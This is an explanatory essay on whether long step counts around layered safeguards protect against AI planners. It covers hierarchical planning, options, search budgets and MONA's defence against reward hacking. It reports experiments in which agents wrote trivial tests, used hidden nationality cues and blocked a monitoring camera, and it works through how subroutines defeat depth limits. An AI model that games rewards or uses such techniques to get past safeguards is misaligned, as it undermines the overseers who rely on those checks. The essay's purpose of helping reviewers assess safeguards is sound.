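# Hierarchical planning and the length of routes around layered safeguards

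## The claim: many steps put a route beyond a limited search

Planning, in artificial intelligence, means working out a sequence of actions to reach a goal from the present situation before taking any of them. A flat planner builds the sequence one small action at a time. A hierarchical planner first chooses the large pieces (take the train, then walk to the office) and leaves the small actions within each piece for later, or to a routine it already has. Researchers have compared the two since at least the 1970s, mostly on puzzles, robots and games. The comparison also matters for AI safety, where some people argue that the number of steps between a system and some harm is itself a form of protection.

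Those arguments start from layered safeguards, meaning protections in series, all of which a system must pass before it can cause harm. A company might run an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as answering questions) on an isolated machine, give it credentials for a single task and put a monitor in front of every outgoing request. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for building this way. It proves that no oversight scheme of finite power can certify absolute safety over an unlimited future, so practical schemes have to narrow the class of agents, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response.

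A circumvention route is a sequence of small actions that gets past every layer of safeguards. The claim is that such a route can be too long for the system to find. The system's planner searches only a limited number of steps ahead, and each layer adds steps, so past some number of layers the route is longer than the planner can search. The claim is appealing because steps are easy to count, and it has a mathematical basis.

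### Planning as a search through a tree

A primitive step is the smallest action in a given description of a task, such as one move in a game, one command at a terminal or one key press. The possible sequences of primitive steps form a tree. Its root is the present position, and each position has a branch for every primitive step the planner could take from there. A plan is a path down from the root. The number of choices at each position is the branching factor, $b$, and the number of steps in the plan is its depth, $d$. A planner with $b$ choices at each of $d$ steps has $b \times b \times \dots \times b = b^d$ candidate plans.

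Chess players have on average between 31 and 35 legal moves, so there are about a thousand possible sequences of two moves and about a million of four. In Go, where the average is near 250, there are almost four billion sequences of four moves.

Most of the work in searching a tree is at the deepest level. The number of positions down to depth $d$ is $1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = (b^{d+1} - 1)/(b - 1)$, and when $b$ is 10, the last level holds about nine-tenths of them. Faster hardware therefore adds little depth. With ten choices at every point, a computer ten times as fast can search one step deeper in the same time, and one a thousand times as fast can search three steps deeper.

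A designer can restrict such a search with a depth limit, which caps how many decisions ahead the planner may look, or with a search budget, which caps how many positions it may examine in total, at any depth. A budget of a billion positions covers every sequence of eight steps when there are ten choices at each point, but only five steps in chess and three in Go (author's arithmetic). The planner need not spread the budget evenly, however. If it can guess which branches are promising, it can ignore most of the tree and follow a few lines very far down, and a single line of 24 steps uses only 24 positions. A depth limit rules this out, so the claim is strongest when the limit is on depth. A reviewer told only that "search is limited" should ask which limit is meant.

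### Why more layers seem to help

Suppose a system has $n$ safeguards and each takes $m$ primitive steps to pass. The circumvention route then has $nm$ steps, and a flat search for it faces $b^{nm}$ sequences. Each additional safeguard multiplies that number by $b^m$, so the planner's search grows exponentially with the number of safeguards while the defender's work grows only linearly. If the search is limited to depth $L$, the route appears to lie $nm - L$ steps out of reach, and each new safeguard widens that margin by $m$.

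The familiar argument for layering is probabilistic. If three layers each stop nine attempts in ten, and they fail independently, one attempt in a thousand gets through all three. The step-count argument doesn't depend on such probabilities. If it holds, the planner never finds a route, so it never makes an attempt.

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) gives a similar formal result. It analyses agents built on large language models and defines a planner that looks $k$ steps ahead and treats every later reward as zero. For a task of $H$ steps, the gap between this planner's result and the best possible one can grow in proportion to $H/(k+1)$. The paper adds that practical agents' effective lookahead is often much shorter than their tasks. This makes agents less useful, but it can help a defender, because a payoff far enough away doesn't affect the agent's choices.

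The result is less reassuring than it looks because it describes the worst case, in which the rewards that matter lie just past the planner's horizon. It shows only that a short-sighted planner does badly on some long tasks, so other long routes may still be within reach. A planner can also take the right steps without looking ahead, for example out of habit.

### Who has proposed a limit, and why

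The bluntest version of the idea, found in forum discussions of agents that choose their actions by tree search, is to reduce the search depth. Its proponents argue that an agent that cannot plan more than a dozen steps ahead cannot keep pretending to behave well for the sake of a later reward. The suggestion depends on doing as much of the planning as possible in the explicit search, where people can inspect the positions under consideration. The agent's learned estimate of future reward can also contain planning, which the depth setting does not limit.

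In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman make a much longer case for short horizons. They want more effort to go into AI systems that are just as powerful but "restricted to short time horizons", partly so that people can use them to monitor other AI systems. Their main reason is that the world is hard to predict. As the horizon grows, forecasts get worse until sophisticated models do no better than rules of thumb, and beyond that point extra intelligence helps little. They also expect powerful systems to come out of training on short-term objectives, because a reward that arrives only after many steps gives a learning system very little signal. They therefore think that humans with good short-term AI would hold their own against an AI with long-term plans.

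Barak and Edelman count winning a game of chess and writing software to a specification as short-term goals. Their long-term goals are on the scale of taking over the world, which involves years of effort and many other parties. A circumvention route of two dozen commands would easily count as short-term by that standard. The essay could therefore be right about strategy over years without supporting a claim about step counts.

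Joe Carlsmith argues more narrowly in the report *Scheming AIs* that much of the work that would make AI safer (finding bugs, running brief experiments, testing security) does not seem to require systems with long-term goals, and that systems without such goals seem less likely to scheme. He also thinks short-sighted systems can serve long-term ends. His example is a person who wants to earn a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI that cares only about immediate approval proposes each next step, and the person approves the good ones, which they can recognise but could not invent. Carlsmith thinks this is much safer than building an AI with the year-long goal. One of his doubts is that people could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term optimiser.

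The example is awkward for the step-count claim. A planner that never looks past its next approval still follows a year-long route, because something outside it supplies the direction. Here a well-meaning person does so, but the planner could follow the same route with the same limited foresight if the direction came from another source.

Others would limit what an agent does. Osogami (2025), in *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, proposes an "autonomy limit", a maximum number of consecutive actions before a human has to step in. Regulators would raise the limit to $T$ actions only after enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. He argues that designers can screen out individually dangerous actions, but nobody can be sure that a sequence of thousands or millions of optimised actions is safe, and the space of dangerous sequences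 grows with length. Such a limit would stop an agent partway through carrying out a long plan, but not prevent it from forming one. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents at all, arguing that tests are unlikely to reveal the agents' dangerous tendencies.

A short horizon also makes an agent's planning easier to check. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) lists limiting planning to $k$ future steps among the ways to contain an agent. This limit makes the tree of decisions decidable, meaning that a procedure can settle questions about it in finite time. The drawback is "strategic blindness to long-term consequences". *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* reaches a comparable result for the overseer,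 showing that a verifier that inspects only a fixed number of interaction steps can efficiently check safety over those steps.

That drawback is the main practical argument against these proposals. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey of safety measures, says that conservative limits on how much an AI system optimises while it runs are unlikely to be cost-effective, since they restrict all planning and execution. Developers have meanwhile trained models to work on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes internal use of one such model, whose persistence gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access after failures that its earlier evaluations had not captured. It then restored limited access, keeping the long horizon but adding new evaluations, further work on the model's alignment,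 monitoring of whole trajectories and more control for users.

There is also an objection in principle to relying on a depth limit, which is meant to make a harmful search come back empty. *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, treats measures of this kind as a second line of defence, for cases where designers have failed both to give the AI safe aims in some domain and to keep it from searching there. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* compares such barriers to the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build and hope never to need. If the plan is that the AI searches and finds nothing, the designers have to worry about strategies they did not imagine. This worry applies to a step count because the count is the length of the shortest route the designers know about, and a shorter one may exist.

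### Six locks

An abstract puzzle puts the claim in its cleanest form. The puzzle and all the arithmetic on it are the author's own.

Suppose six locks stand one behind another. The planner can choose from ten primitive actions at each step, and each lock opens only after one exact sequence of four actions. Once opened, a lock stays open. The planner gets its reward only when the sixth lock opens, and it can search at most eight steps ahead.

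| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Locks (layers of safeguards) | 6 |
| Primitive steps per lock | 4 |
| Length of the circumvention route | 24 steps |
| Branching factor | 10 |
| Sequences of full length | $10^{24}$ |
| Depth limit | 8 |
| Sequences of eight steps | $10^8$ |
| Apparent margin | 16 steps |

At a billion sequences a second, a flat search of every sequence within the depth limit takes a tenth of a second, while a search of the full-length sequences would take about 32 million years. Eight steps are just enough to open the second lock, where there is no reward, so the planner has no reason to prefer any of the hundred million sequences within the limit. A designer who wants the route to exceed the limit by more than 16 steps can add a seventh lock, which raises the margin to 20 and makes the full-length flat search ten thousand times larger. The claim is correct on these terms,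 and a reviewer should accept it.

The objection is that a planner with one stored routine for each lock can choose "open the first lock" as a single action, so the route takes only six decisions. That is within the limit of eight, which removes the 16-step margin and most of the computation the search required. The locks and the depth limit are unchanged, and the system still carries out all 24 primitive steps. Nobody has to write the routines by hand, either. Osogami describes an agent that finds a good sequence of steps by search and then fine-tunes its own language model to produce the whole sequence in one step.

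A subroutine is a stored routine that the planner can choose as if it were one action. A commuter who decides to take the usual train does not plan the walk to the platform, the ticket gate or the choice of carriage, because the routine already includes them. A planner's library is the set of subroutines available to it.

An abstraction is a description of the task that leaves out detail, so that the planner can outline a plan first and fill it in later. Someone planning a drive across a country, for example, picks the cities first and leaves the junctions until the day of the drive. In the puzzle, a planner with an empty library could still list the six locks in order and then solve each one as a separate problem of four steps, provided that it can tell when a lock has opened. It makes more choices in total than a flat planner, six for the outline and 24 for the details, but no single search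 looks more than six decisions ahead.

The decision count is the number of choices a planner makes to specify a route, given its library and its abstractions. The flat planner makes 24 decisions, and a planner with a subroutine for every lock makes six. A planner with subroutines for only five of the locks needs nine decisions, five for those locks and four for the steps of the remaining one, which exceeds the limit. One missing subroutine restores the protection in this case, which is a good reason not to dismiss the claim just because a planner is hierarchical. The route has 24 primitive steps in every case, so counting those steps doesn't distinguish the cases.

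Anyone who has to judge such a claim about a real system needs answers to these questions:

1. What does the limit count as one step: a key press, a command, or a call to a stored routine that sets off a hundred commands?
2. How large is the search once the planner can choose whole subroutines, bearing in mind that a bigger library also means more choices at each point?
3. Which subroutines and learned patterns does the planner already have, including any that nobody put there on purpose?
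4. Does the route have repeated or separable parts that a shorter description could capture, or is every step a fresh problem?
5. Once the planner has a plan, how many steps does the system still have to carry out, and how likely is someone to notice along the way?
6. How do AI agents perform in tests on tasks of similar length?
7. If the step count is a poor measure of protection, which estimate should take its place?

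## Check what the limit counts as one step

In the six-lock puzzle, using one subroutine per lock got the planner around its depth limit of eight only because the limit counted decisions rather than primitive steps. Suppose the designer instead adds up the primitive steps inside each subroutine in a candidate plan and stops the search when the total reaches eight. Two subroutines now reach the limit, so the search ends at the second lock and the margin is 16 steps again, however large the library (author's arithmetic).

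### Five units

The first unit is a level of an explicit search tree, which is one choice from the planner's menu. If the menu includes subroutines, each counts as one. The designer can instead record how many primitive steps each subroutine takes and count those, as in the example above. This doesn't work for an outline, because an entry the planner has not yet filled in has no length to record.

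Many AI agents have no explicit tree, so their developers cap something else, such as tool calls. A tool call is a request from a language model to other software, for instance to run a command or fetch a web page. A subroutine saved as a script counts as one call, however many commands it contains, and an agent that can write programs can produce such scripts itself. But if the agent habitually issues the same four commands in the same order, they count as four calls, even though the agent decided only once. Osogami's proposed cap on consecutive actions has the same ambiguity unless "action" is defined.

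Tokens are the fragments of text, often a few letters long, that a language model reads and writes. A token cap therefore limits the length of the text. Calling a subroutine by name uses few tokens, while writing it out uses the full number even if the model has memorized it. A well-learned pattern does save the tokens the model would otherwise have used to work out what to do.

Elapsed time comes closest to counting what the system does. If the clock runs while the system acts, a subroutine uses as much of the limit as the steps inside it. But software may run a hundred commands in a second, so even a short limit can allow many steps. A clock that runs only while the planner is thinking counts the time spent choosing a subroutine but not the time spent running it.

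The last unit is the step used in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. A training horizon limits how many steps of future reward count towards the present action. A step ends whenever the training set-up gives a reward or lets the environment respond, so a subroutine that runs without interruption between two such points counts as one step.

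The table gives the length of the same six-lock route in each unit. The lengths are the author's arithmetic, assuming that a primitive action takes one second to perform and ten tokens to write, and that the name of a subroutine also takes ten tokens.

| What the limit counts | Empty library | One subroutine per lock |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of a search over the whole menu | 24 | 6 |
| Primitive steps inside the plan | 24 | 24 |
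| Tool calls, with subroutines saved as scripts | 24 | 6 |
| Tool calls, with subroutines learned as habits | 24 | 24 |
| Tokens, with subroutines called by name | 240 | 60 |
| Seconds spent acting | 24 | 24 |
| Training steps, with a response after each menu choice | 24 | 6 |

### Options: one transition for the planner, many for the environment

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave subroutines a formal definition that makes this difference exact. They start from a Markov decision process, or MDP, a model in which the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the action. To its set of states $S$ and primitive actions $A$ they add options. An option is a triple $\langle I, \pi, \beta \rangle$:

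- $I \subseteq S$, the initiation set, contains the states in which the option may start.
- $\pi : S \times A \to [0,1]$, the policy, gives the probability of each primitive action in each state while the option runs.
- $\beta : S \to [0,1]$, the termination condition, gives the probability that the option stops on reaching a given state.

Their example is opening a door. The initiation set contains the states with a door present, the policy covers reaching for, grasping and turning the knob, and the termination condition is met when the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always lasts one step, so the planner can choose from a single set containing both kinds. A macro-operator, the older kind of subroutine, is a fixed sequence of actions. An option can do more because its policy picks each action according to the current state, so it can recover from a mistake.

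To plan with an option, the planner needs to know where it will end and how much reward it will collect on the way. If option $o$ starts in state $s$ and lasts a random number of steps $k$, its model has two parts:

$$r^o_s = E\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k}\right], \qquad p^o_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} p(s',k)\,\gamma^k$$

Here $p(s',k)$ is the probability that the option ends in state $s'$ after $k$ steps, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The planner then improves its estimate $V$ of how good each state is by repeating

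$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_o \left[ r^o_s + \sum_{s'} p^o_{ss'} V(s') \right].$$

The states in between do not appear in this formula. The planner handles a single transition from $s$ to $s'$, while the environment goes through $k$ transitions. Sutton and colleagues describe an MDP with a fixed set of options as a semi-Markov decision process, a decision problem in which choices may take different amounts of time.

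One experiment tested planning with options on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of all moves went in a wrong direction. There were eight options, two for each room, and each led from anywhere in the room to one of its two exits. When the planner used single moves, accurate values spread outwards from the goal by one cell per round of updating, so most cells still had their initial value of zero after two rounds. When it used the options, it had a complete and optimal plan after two rounds.

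That was a favourable case, because the goal was itself a hallway. With the goal in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could never finish the task. A planner with both kinds of action spent two rounds working cell by cell, reached a hallway and then proceeded room by room. By the fourth round its values were nearly right everywhere, at a point where single moves would have covered only the cells within three steps of the goal. So a reviewer cannot dismiss compression by showing that no stored routine ends exactly at the harmful state. Routines that end nearby can shorten most of the route, and primitive steps can cover the rest. (Adding options can also slow planning down, which the calculation of search cost has to allow for.)

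A planner that chooses in large pieces can still change course partway through one. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can check at every primitive step whether to continue its current option or switch to another, by comparing two values it has already computed. The check requires no deeper search, so it doesn't count against a depth limit.

### Discounting by steps or by decisions

Some designers rely on discounting instead of a hard cutoff, so that distant rewards are worth too little to pursue. The effect of discounting also depends on what counts as one step. In the option model above, the exponent $k$ is the number of primitive steps, so rewards that follow a four-step option are discounted four times. A simpler program might discount them only once, for the single decision to take the option.

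If $\gamma = 0.9$ and opening the last of the six locks on the 24th step gives a reward of 1, that reward is worth $0.9^{23} \approx 0.089$ at the start, because a reward on the first step is not discounted. With one option per lock and discounting by primitive steps, each of the first five options multiplies the value of what follows by $0.9^4 \approx 0.656$, and the reward part of the sixth is $0.9^3 = 0.729$, so the product is again 0.089. Discounting by decisions gives $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ (author's arithmetic).

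If we add a harmless reward of 0.2 that is available on the first step and ends the puzzle, a planner that discounts by primitive steps takes it, while one that discounts by decisions goes for the locks. Both have the same library, the same $\gamma$ and the same 24 steps to carry out. But discounting correctly, by primitive steps, doesn't always keep a planner away from the locks. If the harmless reward is only 0.05, both planners go for them. The flat planner with a depth limit of eight still takes the 0.05 because, without the library, its search never reaches the final reward.

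### MONA: a training horizon of one step

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, or MONA, is a training method that makes the horizon as short as possible. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (*MONA*, 2025) designed it at Google DeepMind to counter reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They call a hack multi-step when it needs at least two steps and none of them is enough alone. A human may not recognise such a plan as bad, so MONA is meant to remove the incentive to learn it without anyone having to detect it.

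Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to a high total of present and expected future reward. MONA trains the agent to choose

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a) \right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is approval, an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later on. The overseer has to form this estimate without observing what the action actually led to. If an agent tampers with a sensor now and collects the reward five steps later, that reward never flows back to strengthen the tampering. The paper proves a matching result about incentives: at each step a MONA agent has a reason to influence the present state, reward and approval, but no later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has a reason to influence them all.

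The experiments compared the two kinds of training in three environments built to make hacking possible and easy to measure. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then earned reward for writing code that passed them. It was also rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for making them thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them, so its measured reward was high even though its code did badly on independent tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

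In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any allusion to nationality in the summary. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. An agent that ignores nationality can therefore average at most 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1. The agent trained in the ordinary way scored higher than that with almost no penalties from the monitor. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality, because it had learned to describe the same finances in a gloomier tone for some applicants and to use that tone to decide. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to it.

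Both of those tasks have only two steps. The third, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with one box can score with both. The researchers varied the training horizon from one step upwards. With a horizon of one and good approval, the agent did the task as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. MONA also removed the behaviour from an agent that always hacked at the start.

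The MONA agent had a horizon of one step, but it still crossed the grid and pushed the box to the hole because the approval signal guided each move. The paper proves that with ideal approval (the true future value of each action under the best possible policy), MONA finds the best policy for the whole task, however long the task is. This result formalizes the situation of Carlsmith's would-be billionaire, with the overseer supplying the foresight.

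The protection therefore depends on how the overseer arrives at its approval. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on the result of a frozen model completing the task, the hidden use of nationality returned. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the ideal approval in the grid task with approval from trained classifiers. In the original project's released data, hacking occurred in 91.5 per cent of cases under ordinary training and 0.0 per cent under MONA. Heath's best classifier run also had no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9 per cent of cases, compared with 99.9 per cent under ideal approval. Heath's runs used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails at the task has had little chance to learn the hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned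 approval prevents it.

### How much fits inside one step

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA does not prevent a hack that fits within a single step. They define a step as ending with a reward or with a response from the environment that the agent could react to, and they mention a turn of dialogue or a single web request as natural sizes. In their language-model experiments, a step could contain up to 4,096 tokens, enough for a full set of tests or a complete program.

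In the coding task, a model can cheat within a single step by writing a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2025 that this sometimes happened in the experiments, and that they addressed it by penalising long code. The case for MONA, which its designers call pragmatic, is that hacks within one step are easier to detect and fix than hacks spread over several. This requires steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

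Lindner's rule is to choose the largest step in which the model could neither cause catastrophic harm nor set up a plan that people could not recover from. He imagines letting an agent work for perhaps an hour before someone judges its approach, instead of for a day before someone judges the result. That hour is one step, even if it contains many tool calls. In the puzzle, if the overseer responds after every lock, opening all six takes six steps, and MONA removes the incentive to prepare for the sixth while opening the first. If a single script opens all six before anyone responds, the whole route is one step and the guarantee does not cover it (author's application to the puzzle).

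Filan raised a harder case, in which the AI's single action is to set up another optimiser, such as a computer program or a company. The overseer can approve the action because they correctly predict that the new optimiser will achieve its goal, yet fail to foresee the harmful means it will use. Lindner agreed that such approval brings the eventual outcome back into the training signal, and said they had no general answer.

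One experiment comes close to testing the step-count claim directly. The researchers varied whether blocking the camera took one, two or three boxes. The more boxes it took, the longer they could make the training horizon before the agent learned to hack. This is fair evidence that longer routes made the system safer here. But every step in that grid was a primitive move, and the agent had no stored routine for blocking cameras. The researchers also warn that in practice nobody will know how complex the hack is, so the designer has to make a cautious guess.

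Even when the step is small, an agent that looks $M$ steps ahead can still learn a hack longer than $M$ if the preparation happens to be rewarded within $M$ steps for some other reason. In the puzzle, a small reward for each opened lock would lead a planner with a horizon of four steps to open all six (author's example). Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents are much less dangerous than deliberate search, which seems right where nobody has arranged the rewards along the way. But safeguards often give feedback as an agent passes each layer, so a reviewer should check whether that feedback could act as a reward.

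### Short-sighted training and short-sighted thinking

MONA limits what training rewards but not what the trained system can think of, and the MONA paper doesn't claim otherwise. It points out that language models trained only to predict the next token still produce coherent paragraphs. The paper adds that a MONA agent may "know" how to carry out a hack without having been rewarded for choosing it. If its developers have given the agent a character of its own, that character might lead it to hacks that training never encouraged.

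The essay *Open Problems with Myopia* calls these two things myopic training and myopic cognition. Myopic training may produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it, and the essay acknowledges that nobody has a precise account of what myopic cognition is. Its main example is a button that gives an agent a reward of +1 now and −10 in the next episode. An agent that cares only about the present should press it. An agent that doesn't press it is giving up reward now for more later, as would an agent that pretended to be well-behaved until deployment.

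The essay then describes agents that care only about the present but still refrain from pressing the button. One reasons that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does. If it refrains, its predecessor probably refrained too, so it gives up 1 and avoids a loss of 10. Another does not know what time it is. If pressing the button penalises every agent after time step 1,000, and this agent thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past that point, refraining is better for it now. An agent might also have the short-sighted goal of leaving the button alone.

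These are thought experiments, and they need an agent that reasons about copies of itself or its own place in time, but the worry remains. In a 2026 essay published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, the author considers whether AI systems that seek reward would respond only to the local incentives that shaped them. The author thinks it "worryingly likely" that outsiders could influence them from a distance, for example by promising to reward them later for helping to disempower their developers.

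A limit on explicit search has the opposite gap, since it doesn't affect what training rewarded earlier. A planner that may search only eight steps ahead could have been trained with rewards for complete runs of 24 steps, and may have kept the whole run as a habit.

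## Recalculate the cost of search when subroutines are available

A library gives the planner fewer decisions to make but more choices at each one. The $10^{24}$ sequences in the six-lock puzzle describe a planner with an empty library, so a reviewer has to work that figure out again for a planner that has subroutines. (All arithmetic on the puzzle is again the author's own.)

With $b$ primitive actions available at each point, a flat search for a route of $N$ primitive steps examines about $b^N$ sequences. If the planner also has a library of $m$ subroutines, it has $b + m$ choices at each decision, so a search for a route of $k$ decisions examines about $(b+m)^k$ sequences.

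Suppose the library for the puzzle holds 40 subroutines. Six of them open the six locks, and the other 34 are no use here. The planner has 50 choices at each of six decisions, which makes $50^6$, or about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ sequences. Checking them all at a billion sequences a second takes 16 seconds instead of 32 million years.

### The break-even condition

The library makes the search cheaper as long as

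$$(b+m)^k < b^N.$$

Taking the $k$-th root of both sides and moving $b$ across gives

$$m < b^{N/k} - b.$$

The exponent $N/k$ is the average number of primitive steps per decision. In the puzzle it is $24/6 = 4$, so the advantage would vanish only when the library reached $10^4 - 10 = 9{,}990$ subroutines, even if only six of them were useful.

Because $N/k$ is an exponent, the number of steps each decision covers affects the amount of search far more than the size of the library does. The table compares planners with longer and shorter useful subroutines on the same 24-step route.

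| Decisions for 24 steps | Average steps per decision | Library size at which the advantage vanishes | Sequences with 40 subroutines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 9,990 | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ |
| 8 | 3 | 990 | $3.9 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 9 | 2.7 | about 454 | $2.0 \times 10^{15}$ |
| 12 | 2 | 90 | $2.4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| 16 | 1.5 | about 22 | $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ |

A planner that lacks the subroutine for one lock makes nine decisions. It still fails under the depth limit of eight, but without that limit it needs only about 23 days of computation. At 16 decisions, the 40 subroutines hinder the planner because they make the search about 1,500 times larger than the flat search.

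Both formulas describe exhaustive searches, but few planners search exhaustively. In *Abstracting the Tower of Hanoi*, Knoblock (1990) measured how much abstraction reduced search on a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs. The saving was exponential over breadth-first search, which covers the whole space. It was smaller over depth-first search, which follows one line at a time, and depended on how often the planner had to back up. So the ratio of $b^N$ to $(b+m)^k$ probably overstates how much a library helps a planner that already searches well.

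### A depth limit and a search budget in numbers

The planner with 40 subroutines needs only six decisions, so a depth limit of eight doesn't stop it. The limit wouldn't stop it with 40,000 subroutines either, because a depth limit doesn't restrict the number of choices at each level.

Suppose the designer uses a search budget of $10^8$ positions instead. A flat planner gets no further than before, because there are $10^8$ sequences of eight steps. For a planner with a library, six decisions fit within the budget only if

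$$(10+m)^6 \le 10^8, \quad \text{so} \quad 10 + m \le 21.5.$$

The library can therefore hold at most 11 subroutines, since $21^6$ is about 86 million and $22^6$ is about 113 million. Counting the positions on the way to the last decision raises the smaller figure to 90 million, which still fits. The planner with 40 subroutines would need about 156 times its budget. A budget is harder to defeat because every useless subroutine uses up some of it.

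A planner can still find the right sequence when the budget is too small to try them all. With 12 subroutines, a planner that works level by level and tries the last level's sequences in random order has an 83 per cent chance of reaching the right one before the budget runs out. With 20 subroutines, the chance is about 10 per cent. A designer who needs the search to fail therefore has to leave a wide margin between the budget and the size of the full search.

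Both kinds of limit fail when the planner has a small, well-chosen library. With only the six subroutines that open the locks, it has 16 choices at each decision and about 17 million sequences to examine, which is a sixth of the budget.

A large library of subroutines can require as little search as a small one if most of the subroutines are unavailable at each decision. If the initiation sets allow each lock's subroutine to start only at that lock, and no other subroutine to start at any of the locks, the planner has 11 choices at each decision and fewer than two million possible sequences, however many subroutines are in the library. So $m$ in the formula should be the number of subroutines the planner considers at a typical decision, which may be far smaller than the number in the library.

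Wan and Sutton (2022), in *Toward Discovering Options that Achieve Faster Planning*, turn this into a training objective. Their algorithm looks for options that let a planner solve a set of tasks using few options per solution and considering few at each decision. To limit how many are considered, it learns how likely the planner should be to consider each option in each state. On a version of the four-room grid, planning with the options it found took about as much computation as planning with two hand-designed options.

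Ranking the choices can reduce the search even more. If the right choice is always among the planner's top three, the planner needs to examine only $3^6 = 729$ sequences, and neither the library's size nor the budget matters much.

### Subroutines that slow the search down

Researchers call the extra work that unhelpful subroutines create the utility problem, a term that comes from Steven Minton's work in the 1980s on programs that learn from their own solutions. At every position the planner has to check whether each stored routine applies and where it would lead, so a routine that seldom helps takes more work to check than it saves.

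In *Using Component Abstraction for Automatic Generation of Macro-Actions*, Botea, Müller and Schaeffer (2004) say that macro-operators reduce the search depth but slightly increase the branching factor. Their program generated macro-operators automatically for FF, a widely used planner, in three standard test domains. It tried all the macros on a few simple problems, counted how often each appeared in the solutions, and kept only the best two. In Depots, where trucks and hoists move crates between sites, one macro unloaded a crate and set it down, and the other lifted a crate and loaded it.

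On one hard Depots problem, the two macros cut the number of positions FF expanded from 174,031 to 142, and the running time from 21 minutes to 0.14 seconds. The plan had 44 primitive steps without macros and 45 with them, but the longer plan took only 26 decisions to specify. Cutting the number of decisions by about two-fifths therefore reduced the search more than a thousandfold.

The macros didn't always help. On the last Depots problem, FF expanded about a quarter as many positions with the macros as without them, but took 149 seconds instead of 96 because each position took longer to process. On another problem, it expanded more positions with the macros. The formula $(b+m)^k$ only counts positions, so it doesn't include the extra time per position.

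Botea and colleagues' figures also show that a good planner searches far less than an exhaustive search would. Expanding 174,031 positions to find a plan of 44 steps is equivalent to following about 1.3 branches per step (author's rough estimate, the 44th root of 174,031). FF ignores most of the tree because it scores each position by solving a simplified version of the remaining problem. When a reviewer applies the formulas to a real planner, $b$ should be the number of branches the planner seriously pursues, if anyone has measured it, because the number of legal actions can be much too high.

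In *Macro-FF*, Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues (2005) added a second method, which extracts macros from the solutions to training problems. They entered the resulting planner in an international planning competition and reported a large reduction in search effort in complex domains where the program could infer some structure. They too filtered the macros before using them.

Much larger libraries can also reduce search. In *Efficient Black-Box Planning Using Macro-Actions with Focused Effects*, Allen, Katz and colleagues (2020) gave their planner a simulator but no description of what each action does. The planner judged progress by counting the features of the current state that differed from the goal. The researchers then searched for macros whose net effect changes as few features as possible, and added these to the primitive actions. For Rubik's Cube, they added 576 macros to the twelve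 quarter turns. Without macros, greedy search had solved none of the 100 scrambled cubes after two million positions. With them, it solved all 100, examining an average of about 171,000 positions per cube.

| Test | Macros added | Without macros | With macros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots, problem 8 (Botea and colleagues) | 2 | 174,031 positions | 142 positions |
| Satellite, problem 22 (Botea and colleagues) | 2 | 290,657 positions | 111 positions |
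| Depots, problem 11 (Botea and colleagues) | 2 | 574 positions | 716 positions |
| 15-puzzle (Allen and colleagues) | 192 | 30,841 positions | 4,952 positions |
| Tower of Hanoi (Allen and colleagues) | 8 | 78% solved | 100% solved |
| Rubik's Cube (Allen and colleagues) | 576 | 0% solved | 100% solved |
| Depot (Allen and colleagues) | 8 | 74% solved | 60% solved |

Finding the macros for the cube took up to a million simulated moves, but the planner did this only once for all 100 problems. A reviewer who counts only the final search will miss this earlier work, though it offers no protection if the system did it long ago. The ratios come from puzzles and transport problems, so they don't carry over to safeguards. For safeguards too, however, the effect of a library can range from a slight loss to a gain of several thousandfold, and the number of subroutines alone doesn't predict the effect.

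### When costs add instead of multiplying

The calculations so far assume that the planner judges a sequence only when it is complete. If it can instead tell when each lock opens, it can solve the locks one at a time, with up to $10^4$ sequences for each. The whole route then costs at most

$$6 \times 10^4 = 60{,}000$$

sequences, with no library at all. That is less than a thousandth of the $10^8$ budget.

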